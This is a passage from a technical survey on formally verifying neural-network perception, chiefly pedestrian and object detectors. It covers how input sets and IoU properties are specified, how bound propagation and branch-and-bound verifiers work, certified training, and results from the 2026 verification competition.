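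For scenes that aren't flat, the ranges can be far smaller. The MetaRoom benchmark, which the 2026 competition also used, projects a dense three-dimensional point cloud of a room into images of 32 by 56 pixels. A classifier with 20 possible labels must output the same label while the camera moves along one axis or turns around another. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the permitted movement. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second, and travels 1.4 metres between frames of a camera taking ten images a second.

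MetaRoom also loses part of the advantage of describing a physical cause, because its specification records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the camera movement and lets every pixel vary independently within that range. If an edge crosses a pixel, the range becomes wide, and the set of covered images includes many that no camera movement would produce. This is probably one reason the movements have to be so small.

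### Scenes and objects with known geometry

A detailed model of a scene removes the need for flat surfaces. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) works with Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. Given a range of camera movement, it computes a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. These bounds can help prove that no object comes into view while the camera pans through a certain angle. But the guarantee applies to the reconstructed scene, where only the camera moves.

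In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) enclose all possible images of a known object, such as a stop sign or runway markings, and use this enclosure to work backwards from an image to the camera's position. They describe the object as flat polygons with known corners. Six numbers then determine the view, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation.

Before the camera is in use, the method divides the range of possible views into boxes. For each box, it calculates where every corner of the object could appear and marks all the pixels the object could cover. When the camera records an image, the method discards each box whose marked pixels cannot account for it. It then narrows the remaining boxes, because a corner's position in the image limits which views could have produced it. The narrowed boxes provably contain the true view, as long as the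 object's shape is right, the pinhole model holds, the sensor picks up the object's edges, and noise affects no more than a preset number of pixels.

In a simulated landing, the result contained the true view in every trial and covered less than 1% of the original range on average. It also contained the true view for all 138 real images of a warning sign for slow vehicles, with two to three seconds of computing per image. The noise limit in that experiment, 3,072 pixels or 1% of the image, was based on measurement. The guarantee would not cover an image with more noise.

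The proof works because a sign has a fixed shape and a handful of numbers determine its outline in the image. A walking person's outline changes with every step, and also with a coat, rucksack or umbrella. The method allows some uncertainty about the object's shape, so one could try describing a person as a rough outline with movable corners. But if each hand can be half a metre to either side of its usual place, the area the person might cover grows from 60 centimetres wide to 1.6 metres. The enclosure would still be sound, but a litter bin or a parked motorcycle would also fit inside it. The method also uses black-and-white images in which the object stands out clearly, whereas a pedestrian detector has to handle the colours and folds of clothing and whatever is behind the person.

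### Images from simulators and generative networks

A simulator knows where it has placed each pedestrian, which removes the need to recognize one from pixels. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed making the simulator part of the property. Let s describe a scene, including the weather, the road and the position of every pedestrian. If g is the simulator and p the perception network, the property has the form

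for every scene s in S, Φ(s, p(g(s))).

The simulator turns s into an image, the network processes the image, and Φ compares the output with the positions recorded in s. Φ might require the network to recover those positions within a tolerance. It can also drop this requirement for hidden people, because s records the position of everything that might hide them.

A proof would then cover every scene the simulator can produce, including those nobody thought of testing. But the verifier needs a mathematical description of the simulator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues demonstrated their idea on small black-and-white images with obstacles one pixel wide, where the network has to raise an alert if an obstacle appears in the bottom half. These images are easy to describe mathematically because each pixel is either black or white. A realistic driving simulator can have millions of parameters, and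 the researchers left translating one into logic to future work. Even with a complete translation, applying the proof to real pedestrians would require assuming that simulated people look enough like them.

A generative network is easier to handle, because a verifier can treat it as additional layers. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a generator that draws a vehicle ahead of the car. The generator takes the vehicle's distance and four other numbers that control the surroundings, and produces images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the distance the generator received. The same setup with a pedestrian instead of a vehicle would come close to what emergency braking needs.

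Such a proof covers the generator's images, even unrealistic ones. If the generator draws a person 40 metres away as a grey smudge, the verifier checks the detector's response to that smudge. The generator makes each 4,096-pixel image from only five numbers, so a real photograph will almost never match a generated image exactly. Applying the result to real photographs would require a bound on the distance between each photograph and the nearest generated image, and a proof that also covers all images within that distance of the generated ones.

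The numbers that control the surroundings are also hard to interpret. A benchmark for an aircraft on a taxiway uses two of them, both ranging from −0.8 to 0.8, and nobody can say how much fog or glare that range includes. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that because such numbers have no physical meaning, users must choose wide ranges, which makes the set of images unnecessarily large and verification harder. The model it proposes generates each image from the physical state alone. This makes the set smaller and the proof easier, but each state now produces only one image. Unless the state includes clothing and lighting, a person 20 metres ahead always appears in the same clothes and the same light.

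### Sets defined by the network's own neurons

Another option is to define the set using values inside the network. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) does this for an Audi network that takes a camera image and calculates the next point a car should drive towards. The researchers wanted to prove that it never steers far to the left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a second network, called an "input characterizer", to recognize such images from the values of neurons near the output.

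The verifier then searches for neuron values that make the characterizer output "bends right" while the main network steers left. It can skip the millions of pixels and all the earlier layers. If the search covers every combination of neuron values, it finds counterexamples that no road image would produce. The researchers therefore limited it to the ranges that occurred in the training data, including the ranges of the differences between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever a value leaves its range, because the proof does not apply outside it.

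A study using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway proved that a neural network never steers far left on a right-hand bend, but could not prove that it never steers straight ahead there. The first proof also depends on the characterizer, which identifies images of right-hand bends. If the characterizer misses some bends, the proof does not cover those images, and the guarantee becomes statistical. When 1% of all images are bends it misses, the claim holds with a probability of 99%.

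This approach is nearly circular when applied to pedestrians. A characterizer for "this image contains a pedestrian" is a pedestrian detector, and it uses the same neurons as the detector under test. If the early layers discard information about a person in a dark coat, both are likely to miss that person, and the proof then leaves out the image without any indication. A related problem appeared in the Audi experiments, where the characterizer for other vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network had discarded information it didn't need for steering.

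Geng and colleagues do without a second network. They classify each neuron as on or off and look for a pattern that images of the same digit share. A neuron belongs to the pattern if it is on in at least a chosen share of the training images, or off in at least that share. Lowering the required share adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. For the digit 1, the results were:

| Required share of training images | Test images of a 1 that match (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that match |
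|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

The pattern in the first row covers almost every image of a 1, but it is too loose to verify. Even within 0.2 of a single photograph, the verifier found matching images that the network labeled as one of four other digits. The verifier proved that the network never gives an image matching the pattern in the second row any label other than 1. That pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, whereas pixel balls around the training images cover none of them.

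This covers far more images, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The proof establishes that the network outputs "1" whenever its neurons activate in the pattern typical of a 1. The image doesn't have to show a 1, and the set includes meaningless images that happen to produce the same pattern. An unusual 1 that the network misclassifies doesn't match the pattern, so the proof doesn't cover it. A missed pedestrian would probably fall outside a "pedestrian" pattern in the same way, and missed pedestrians are what a safety engineer most wants the proof to cover.

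### Specifications in ordinary language

Engineers usually state requirements in sentences. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates such sentences into input sets. One example requires a classifier to still recognize a pedestrian when the cars in the image are unclear. A large language model extracts the object, "cars", and the operation, "add noise". Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a written description, draws boxes around the cars in a given photograph. If the user approves the boxes, the system generates an input set in which only the pixels inside them may change. An ordinary verifier then checks the classifier on that set.

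In tests with photographs of birds, the language models identified the right object in 85% to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95% to 98%. The best single setting located the object in the image correctly only 55% of the time, though at least one setting did so in 83% of cases.

An error at this stage does not make the verifier's answer wrong, but it means the verifier answers a different question from the one the user asked. If Grounding DINO finds only one of two cars, the verifier can correctly prove that noise on that car is harmless, while the user believes the proof covers both. The approval step is meant to catch such errors, so the specification depends partly on a person's judgement. But in the published algorithm, the user approves only the location. Someone who asked about a darker image could approve the right box without noticing that the language model had selected "add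 noise".

The sentences can also describe only sets of images that the system can define. It supports nine operations on images, such as removing an object, rotating it or changing its brightness, and each applies to one particular photograph. None of them changes a person's clothes, so the system can't define the set of images needed for "The detector finds the pedestrian whatever she is wearing."

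### From single images to an operational design domain

Proofs about single images are far from covering an ODD, as a rough calculation shows. A stretch of road 50 metres long and 6 metres wide, divided into squares with sides of 10 centimetres (the movement in the runway test), has 30,000 positions for one pedestrian. If there were only 100 kinds each of posture, clothing, lighting and road, the number of combinations would be 30,000 × 100⁴, or 3 trillion. With the MetaRoom movement of 0.00001 metres in either direction, covering the 50-metre length alone would take 2.5 million steps. Even then, the proofs would not cover clothing that differs from the 100 kinds chosen.

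Certified accuracy gives only a statistical estimate for new images, as ordinary test accuracy does. If a verifier proves the pixel balls around 66% of randomly chosen test images, then about 66% of new images from the same source should have provable balls too. The estimate doesn't identify which ones, so someone would have to run the verifier on each new image. Even then, a new image has no label, so the proof would show only that the detector's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

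Some researchers try to relate proofs to a wider range of conditions. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) seeks proofs for steering in conditions that nobody has driven in. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that many existing guarantees assume a fixed limit on perception errors or a single known error distribution, and that either assumption can fail in a new environment. They propose linking the proof's perception model to its validation on data, so that engineers can judge how well the model fits the place where the system will operate. They tested this on a synthetic example and a toy problem in which a car must climb a hill, both far simpler than a street with pedestrians.

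## How a detector's task becomes a property a tool can check

A verifier checks properties of the numbers a network computes. "The detector still finds the pedestrian" is a statement about boxes, and the number of boxes can change from one image to the next. IoU, the usual measure of whether a box is correct, is not a network output either. Researchers therefore have to restate the property in terms of numbers the network computes before a verifier can check it, and each published restatement leaves out part of what a detector does.

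### Three failures written as formulas

Elboher and colleagues start from a pixel ball around one photograph. Suppose the photograph has m labels, G₁ to Gₘ, and the detector returns n boxes, D₁ to Dₙ. With τ as the required IoU, they define three failures:

- Misdetection: n < m, or some label has an IoU below τ with every box.
- Misclassification: n < m, or there is a label for which every box has either an IoU below τ or the wrong class.
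- Overdetection: n > m, or there is a box for which every label has either an IoU below τ or a different class.

In symbols, a misdetection occurs when

n < m or ∃i ∀j : IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) < τ,

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The detector is robust against a failure if no image in the ball causes it.

These formulas compare the numbers of boxes and labels but do not pair each box with a label. Suppose two people have labels 40 pixels wide, one 8 pixels to the right of the other. A single box halfway between them has an IoU of 36/44, or 0.82, with each label. If the detector also puts a box around a lamp post, it has returned two boxes for two people, so the misdetection formula does not flag an error. The overdetection formula would flag the lamp post, but neither formula shows that the two people shared one box.

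### Computing overlap without division

IoU is a ratio of two areas that both depend on the image, and most verifiers do not support division. Elboher and colleagues therefore leave the original network as it is and add layers after its output. For one label and one predicted box, the new layers work as follows:

1. They find the edges of the shared rectangle. Its left edge is the larger of the two left edges, its right edge is the smaller of the two right edges, and the same rule gives the top and bottom.
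2. They subtract to get the rectangle's width and height, replacing any negative result with zero.
3. They multiply width by height to get the shared area, A_I.
4. They add the areas of the two boxes and subtract A_I to get the combined area, A_U.
5. They compute z = A_I − τ·A_U.

Since A_U is positive, the IoU exceeds τ exactly when z is greater than zero. The verifier therefore checks whether z is positive for every image in the ball. For the 40 by 100 label used earlier and τ = 0.5, the narrow box inside the label gives z = 3,000 − 0.5 × 4,000 = 1,000 and passes. The wide box around the label gives z = 4,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −1,000 and fails.

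Most of these steps suit a neural network. The larger of two numbers a and b equals a + max(0, b − a), and max(0, ·) is the ReLU, an operation that most verifiers handle. Elboher and colleagues describe their encoding as needing only subtraction and multiplication by known numbers. That is true of the last step, but step 3 and the area of the predicted box each multiply a width by a height, and both vary with the image. A verifier limited to linear layers and ReLUs therefore could not process the encoding exactly. Containment would avoid the problem, because it needs only four comparisons between edges and no areas.

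For misclassification, the verifier checks separately whether z stays positive and whether the class stays correct. Proving both proves the property, and a counterexample to either refutes it. Each check has a time limit, which doubles until the property is proved or refuted.

All of this applies only to detecting a single object. Detectors of several objects rely on post-processing, which Elboher and colleagues left to future work, so their networks return exactly one box for an image with exactly one label. A misplaced box is then both a misdetection and an overdetection, and the comparison of n with m is never needed. Because such a network always returns a box, it cannot miss a person by returning nothing or report that a road is empty.

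### Results for digits, runways and traffic signs

The researchers trained one small detector for each of three datasets. Each image in the digit dataset shows one handwritten digit at a random position on a black background.

| Dataset | Image size | Parameters in the network's main part | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90 × 90 | 2.0 million | 0.86 |
| Runways | 224 × 224 | 16.9 million | 0.52 |
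| Traffic signs | 64 × 64 | 2.0 million | 0.73 |

They used α,β-CROWN to check the first 100 images of each dataset at 17 values of ε, for 1,700 checks per dataset. The verifier proved more properties as ε shrank. At the five smallest and five largest values of ε, it exceeded a five-minute limit in fewer than 12% of cases.

The pass mark τ had a large effect. For traffic signs with ε = 0.01, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 increased the number of counterexamples from 4 to 28 to 58. With ε = 0.0001, the number of proofs fell from 100 to 84 to 55. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, which should hardly move a box. Most of the 45 images without a proof at τ = 0.7 therefore probably had a box with an IoU below 0.7 before any pixel was changed. The runway network has a similar weakness, since its average IoU barely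 exceeds 0.5. A counterexample for such a network may show only that its original box was poor.

### Bounding IoU with intervals

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) bounds IoU outside the network. For each edge of the predicted box, an existing verifier first computes a range that includes every position the edge takes for images in the input set. The method then calculates a lower limit on the IoU of any box whose edges lie in those ranges. If that limit reaches the pass mark, the property holds.

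Suppose the verifier shows that each predicted edge stays within 5 pixels of the matching edge of the 40 by 100 label. The predicted box then has an area between 30 × 90 = 2,700 and 50 × 110 = 5,500 square pixels, and its overlap with the label is between 2,700 and 4,000 square pixels.

Cohen and colleagues compare two ways to continue. Vanilla, their baseline, bounds each operation separately. The combined area is at most 4,000 + 5,500 − 2,700 = 6,800, so

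IoU ≥ 2,700 / 6,800 = 0.397.

This is true but doesn't prove that the IoU meets a threshold of 0.5. The calculation takes the shared area from the smallest possible box and the predicted area from the largest, and no box can be both. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit of 4,000 / 2,700 = 1.48, although IoU can never exceed 1.

Optimal, their improved method, bounds IoU as a whole. It uses the fact that moving one predicted edge towards the matching edge of the label never lowers IoU, wherever the other three edges are. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to consider. The lowest IoU among them belongs to the 30 by 90 box inside the label:

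IoU ≥ 2,700 / 4,000 = 0.675.

Optimal thus proves the threshold from the same ranges. For this label, Vanilla can prove it only if the edges move by at most 3 whole pixels, whereas Optimal can prove it for movements of up to 8. Both methods tolerate less movement when the object is small. For a label 12 pixels wide and 30 high, Optimal can prove the threshold only if the edges move by at most 2 whole pixels.

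The runway test used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavik's domestic airport, seen in clear weather from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. The table shows the share of boxes that each method proved would keep an IoU of at least 0.5. Both methods used ranges from CROWN, a tool that bounds a network's outputs.

| Change to the image | Size of change | Vanilla | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
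| Noise in every pixel | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The improvement is real, but the image changes are tiny. On a 0-to-1 scale, noise of 0.0008 is about a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is too small for the image to record. The detector did worst when the aircraft was far from the runway. For one distant view, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34.

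Good ranges matter as much as good arithmetic. Optimal's proved share at the lower noise level fell from 97.2% to 8.3% with a coarser version of CROWN that needs less computation, and to zero with the simplest method of computing ranges.

Optimal is exact only for the ranges it receives, and those ranges treat the box's four edges as independent. Suppose a predicted box matches the true box, which is 40 pixels wide, and noise can only slide the prediction sideways by up to 5 pixels. The true worst IoU is 35/45, or 0.78, but the ranges also permit a box that is 5 pixels short on both sides, so Optimal reports 30/40, or 0.75. Elboher and colleagues' extra layers could in principle avoid this loss, because they make the overlap calculation part of the network, where the verifier can track edges that move together.

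Their own comparison does not show that advantage. They report that their method settled about 70% more questions than the best interval method they tested, but the gain came from counterexamples, which interval methods do not supply. For digits, their method produced 183 proofs and 240 counterexamples, while Optimal with the coarser ranges produced 240 proofs. For runways, their method produced 135 proofs, compared with 263 from Optimal. The published runway counts are 40 short of the total in the text, but even 40 more proofs would leave their method behind. The comparison also left out Optimal with full CROWN ranges, the best combination in Cohen and colleagues' tests. The extra layers are more useful than the interval method for finding a detector's faults, but the interval method was better at proving that a box stays in place on both datasets.

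### Boxes that delete other boxes

Neither approach covers non-max suppression, and leaving it out can make a proof irrelevant to what the detector finally returns. Suppose the network produces two boxes for one pedestrian, both the size of the 40 by 100 label:

| Box | Shift to the right | IoU with the label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 pixels | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| B | 18 pixels | 0.38 | 0.81 |

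The two boxes have an IoU of 0.54 with each other. With a typical overlap limit of 0.45, non-max suppression keeps B because it has the higher score and deletes A. The detector would therefore misdetect the pedestrian even if a verifier had proved that A stays acceptable for every image in the set.

The outcome depends on which score is higher, so a tiny change to the image can replace one box with another. A network with 845 candidate boxes has 356,590 pairs that might interact, and an exact model has to allow for each pair's score order and overlap. Deleting a box can also preserve another box that the first would have deleted.

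A proof can avoid this problem by showing that every image in the set meets a stronger condition. At least one box above the score threshold must be acceptable, and so must every other box above the threshold that overlaps it enough to delete it. The final output will then contain an acceptable box, whatever the order of the scores. The condition is likely to fail when two people stand close together, because the second person's box may overlap the first person's box without being an acceptable detection of the first person.

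Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, changes the post-processing instead. He worked with PIXOR, a network that finds cars in lidar data seen from above, and replaced suppression with an algorithm he calls non-max-inclusion:

1. Discard every box below the score threshold and sort the rest by score.
2. Take the box with the highest score and start a group with it.
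3. Move every remaining box that overlaps it strongly into the group.
4. Return one box large enough to contain the whole group.
5. Repeat with the boxes that are left.

If any box in a group contains the labelled object, the returned box does too. In the example above, neither box contains the pedestrian, because A starts 6 pixels too far to the right and B starts 18 pixels too far. Enlarging both boxes by 6 pixels on every side makes A contain the pedestrian, so the merged box does too. Non-max suppression would still have returned only B, which starts 12 pixels too far to the right even after the enlargement.

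Cheng derives the necessary margin from the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. His loss reaches zero for an object only when its score passes the threshold and every other predicted value is within a set tolerance of the label. If the tolerance for the centre is 10 centimetres in each direction, the margin for displacement must exceed √(10² + 10²), or about 14 centimetres. Errors in size and angle require a larger margin. With this margin and non-max-inclusion, at least one returned box is certain to contain the labelled car.

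The guarantee covers labelled training examples whose loss is zero. A variant extends it to inputs that produce nearly the same values as those examples at a chosen layer, but neither version covers a car the network has never seen. Non-max-inclusion also gives no guarantee about IoU, because a merged box may be much larger than the object.

In Cheng's prototype, up to 20 boxes described a single car, and merging them could require a box 60% wider and 30% longer. He treats false positives in highly automated cars as a performance issue. But he notes that they are critical for safety in emergency braking, where a driver remains in control, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

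Overlapping boxes are harder to interpret in camera images than in a view from above. Two cars cannot occupy the same piece of road, so strongly overlapping boxes in PIXOR's output usually describe one car. In a photograph, a pedestrian 10 metres away can overlap another who is 30 metres away. Non-max-inclusion would merge their boxes into one that covers both people but no longer shows how far away each one is.

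### A small YOLO detector as a benchmark

The verification competition's YOLO benchmark, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, handles many candidate boxes by requiring a weaker property. According to Ladner and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN built the benchmark from YOLOv2, a later version of YOLO, and replaced most of the network with a much smaller one. They also trained the resulting network on deliberately perturbed images, which tends to improve robustness.

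Each cell of the 13 by 13 grid covers 4 by 4 pixels of the input and produces 125 numbers, 25 for each of its five boxes. A pedestrian measuring 60 by 160 pixels in the original YOLO's 448-pixel image would measure about 7 by 19 pixels in this input. The network's exact size is unclear, because the competition's overview table gives almost the same figures for it as for a set of database networks. The table lists 1 to 308 inputs, far fewer than the image's 8,112 colour values.

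The property only requires some box to keep identifying the object, so one reliable box is enough to prove it. A counterexample has to make all 845 boxes fail at once, which may partly explain why no tool found one in 2026. The property also allows different boxes to identify the object in different images, as a real detector would.

As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the property sets no minimum IoU, so it would allow a correctly labeled box that has moved away from the object, unless the benchmark's files restrict the box's position in a way the description omits. It also does not limit false positives or require the detector to find a second person, and it leaves out non-max suppression.

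This property is therefore weaker than Elboher and colleagues' requirement on a single box, but it applies to a network that more closely resembles a working detector. A combined property would require one of the 845 boxes to exceed both the score threshold and the required IoU. The extra layers for z could encode the IoU condition, but they would have to repeat the area calculation for every box that might qualify.

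### How close this work comes to pedestrians

Searches of recent preprints turn up no formally verified pedestrian detector, though one may exist elsewhere. The YOLO benchmark may include people, since its 25 numbers per box are enough to cover the 20 classes of the original YOLO, including "person". Ladner and colleagues do not say which objects the benchmark's 72 instances involve.

The clearest case of verification with a person class is an Airbus prototype classifier for taxiing aircraft. It sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative", meaning no object. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prototype classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. The paper then checks how much the noise, brightness and contrast of each correctly classified image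 could change before the prototype's answer changed.

A proof for a large range of noise also covers every smaller range, and a counterexample in a small range also lies in every larger one. These two facts settled 59% of the questions about noise and brightness without running the verifier. The classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to the other two changes. The published percentages combine all four classes, so they do not show how well it recognizes people. The classifier also never has to locate a person, because each image is a crop already centred on the object.

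Writing a property for a full detector is easier than proving it. *ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) defines two properties for a version of the detector YOLOX that finds harbour walls in sonar images. Both require a chosen box to keep its class and a high enough score when the image changes. In the first, every pixel may change by a small percentage. In the second, randomly chosen rows may darken, as happens when a sonar device briefly leaves the water in a storm. The same kind of property could be used for a pedestrian detector whose camera loses rows of pixels.

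Aubard and colleagues judged that a full proof was beyond their computing resources, so they counted a property as satisfied if an automated attack found no counterexample within two minutes. They state that this is not a formal guarantee. The team used the failures found by the attacks to retrain the detector.

*LipSSD* (2026), a study of robust detectors, describes formal verification as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets". Depth adds to the difficulty as well as the number of parameters, because a verifier's bounds usually become looser with each layer they pass through. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters, fewer than half as many as the runway network that Elboher and colleagues verified, but it has 191 layers, while the runway network has five.

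## How verifiers reach a verdict, and whether it holds for the deployed software

Once a property is a statement about a network's outputs, a verifier has to work out which outputs are possible. It cannot run the network on every image in the set, so it calculates bounds, which are limits that the output stays within for every image in the set. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the three main techniques:

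y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

ReLU(x) returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from −1 to 0, the second ReLU stays at 0 and y rises from 0 to 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, both ReLUs rise at the same rate, so y stays at 1. The exact range of y is therefore 0 to 1. Now suppose y is the raw score of the only box around a pedestrian, and the software keeps the box if y is at least −0.5.

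### Intervals, lines and cases

Interval propagation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here x + 1 and the first ReLU's output both lie between 0 and 2, and the second ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The computed bounds on y are therefore 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because y could equal −1 only if x were −1 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second. The verifier cannot show that y stays above −0.5, so it returns "unknown" even though the property is true. The bounds loosen in the same way from layer to layer in a deep network, where all the neurons depend on the same pixels.

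Linear relaxation, the technique behind CROWN, keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU's curve between two straight lines. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so the first ReLU simply returns x + 1. The second ReLU can be on or off. A line through the two ends of its curve lies on or above it everywhere, which gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0,

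and the verifier has proved that the software keeps the box.

An upper limit on y needs a line below the second ReLU instead. Any line ax with a slope a between 0 and 1 works, so y ≤ x + 1 − ax. A slope of 0 gives a limit of 2, a slope of 0.5 gives 1.5, and a slope of 1 gives the exact answer, 1. α-CROWN refines this method by searching for the slopes that give the tightest bound. In a large network, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the bound and the exact answer.

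Branch and bound closes the gap by dividing the problem into cases. If the verifier splits the example at x = 0, the second ReLU is off throughout the left half and on throughout the right half. On the left, y = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. On the right, y = x + 1 − x = 1. The exact range is therefore 0 to 1. Splitting helps interval bounds much less, because they are computed without cancelling the two x terms on the right. They give 0 to 2 for that half, and even if it is split into ten equal pieces, they give 0.9 to 1.1 for each piece.

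For each case, the verifier calculates bounds and looks for a counterexample. If the bounds prove the property, that case is finished. If they don't, and the verifier finds no counterexample, it splits the case again. If the software had required a score of 0.2, the bounds for the left half would not have proved the property, and running the network at x = −1 would have produced a counterexample with y = 0. The order of the cases matters for refuting a property, because one counterexample is enough, while a proof has to cover every case. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a tree search to choose the next case.

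α,β-CROWN, the tool that has come up throughout the earlier results, combines these techniques. The β stands for a method of feeding each split back into the line calculations, so that the bounds in a case make use of which ReLUs are on there. The tool processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

### Why exact answers can take so long

Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of cases to check. Twenty of them give about a million cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually settle most cases early, but no method can guarantee this, because ReLU networks can encode hard logic problems.

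A logic puzzle can consist of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold. If 1 means true and 0 means false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The expression ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network's first output can be 1 minus the sum of such terms, one for each clause, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A second output sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring the sum to be at most 0 rules out intermediate values. Deciding whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is therefore the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

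Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, as is solving logic puzzles with three-part clauses (3-SAT). For both problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but unless P = NP, no algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Proving that no counterexample exists can be harder, since there may be no short proof.

This describes the worst case. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks encoding such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. The competition's ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 neurons and five inputs. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original verification runs took seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds each. With only five inputs, a tool can also split the input ranges, but halving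 the range of each of the 8,112 colour values in a 52-by-52-pixel image would produce about 10²⁴⁴² pieces.

Completeness is therefore less useful in practice than it sounds. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, answering only some of the questions it is given. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can answer more of them if given more time.

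### Training a network to be provable

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training. Ordinary training reduces the error on each photograph, while certified training also reduces an upper bound on the error anywhere in a pixel ball around that photograph. This pushes most ReLUs to stay either on or off throughout the ball, so the verifier has to split few of them into separate cases.

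The price is accuracy. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, well above the certified networks described earlier. A wider version of one of them shows how accuracy and provability can pull apart:

| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 2/255 | Correct | Proved correct throughout the ball | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

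α,β-CROWN proved a smaller share of images safe for the wider network than for the narrower one, but the wider network may not be less robust. If all its undecided images turned out to be safe, its share would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network.

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, whatever the training method. The uniformly grey image that ruled out very large balls is also in small ones when contrast is low. If a pedestrian's coat at dusk has a pixel value of 40 and the road behind it has a value of 56, an ε of 8/255 lets both move to 48. The ball around a photograph of the empty road includes the same uniform image, so a detector cannot be correct throughout both balls. It therefore cannot be robust to changes of eight steps and still distinguish people whose contrast with the background is 16 steps or less, who may be the people who most need detecting at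 night.

### What the tools can settle

The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so a perfect total is 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points, and had also won the year before. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the judges found no wrong answers from it on the main benchmarks.

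The closest benchmark to pedestrian detection is the small YOLO detector, whose property requires at least one box to keep identifying the object. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the previous year's results. The benchmark had 72 instances in both years, and no tool refuted any of them.

| Tool | Proved in 2025 | Left open in 2025 | Proved in 2026 | Left open in 2026 |
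|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 11 | 66 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | – | 64 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 20 | 64 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 32 | 50 | 22 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | – | 8 | 64 |
| NNV | 71 | 1 | 0 | 72 |

SuperSimple uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound, so the gap between 8 and 66 roughly indicates how much branch and bound adds, though part of the gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The images may have differed between the two years, so a gain of five proofs could be due to chance.

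NNV dropped from 71 to 0, and it would be unwise to count the 71 as proofs. NNV offers several methods, one of which gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and Kaulen and colleagues do not say which it used for YOLO. On another benchmark that year, with 200 questions about CIFAR-100 images, NNV reported 190 proofs while α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 questions had both a reported proof and a counterexample.

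This kind of verification is also too slow for live images, so it belongs in the laboratory, on stored photographs. The YOLO benchmark allows an average of five minutes per image, and in that time a camera taking ten images a second would record 3,000 more.

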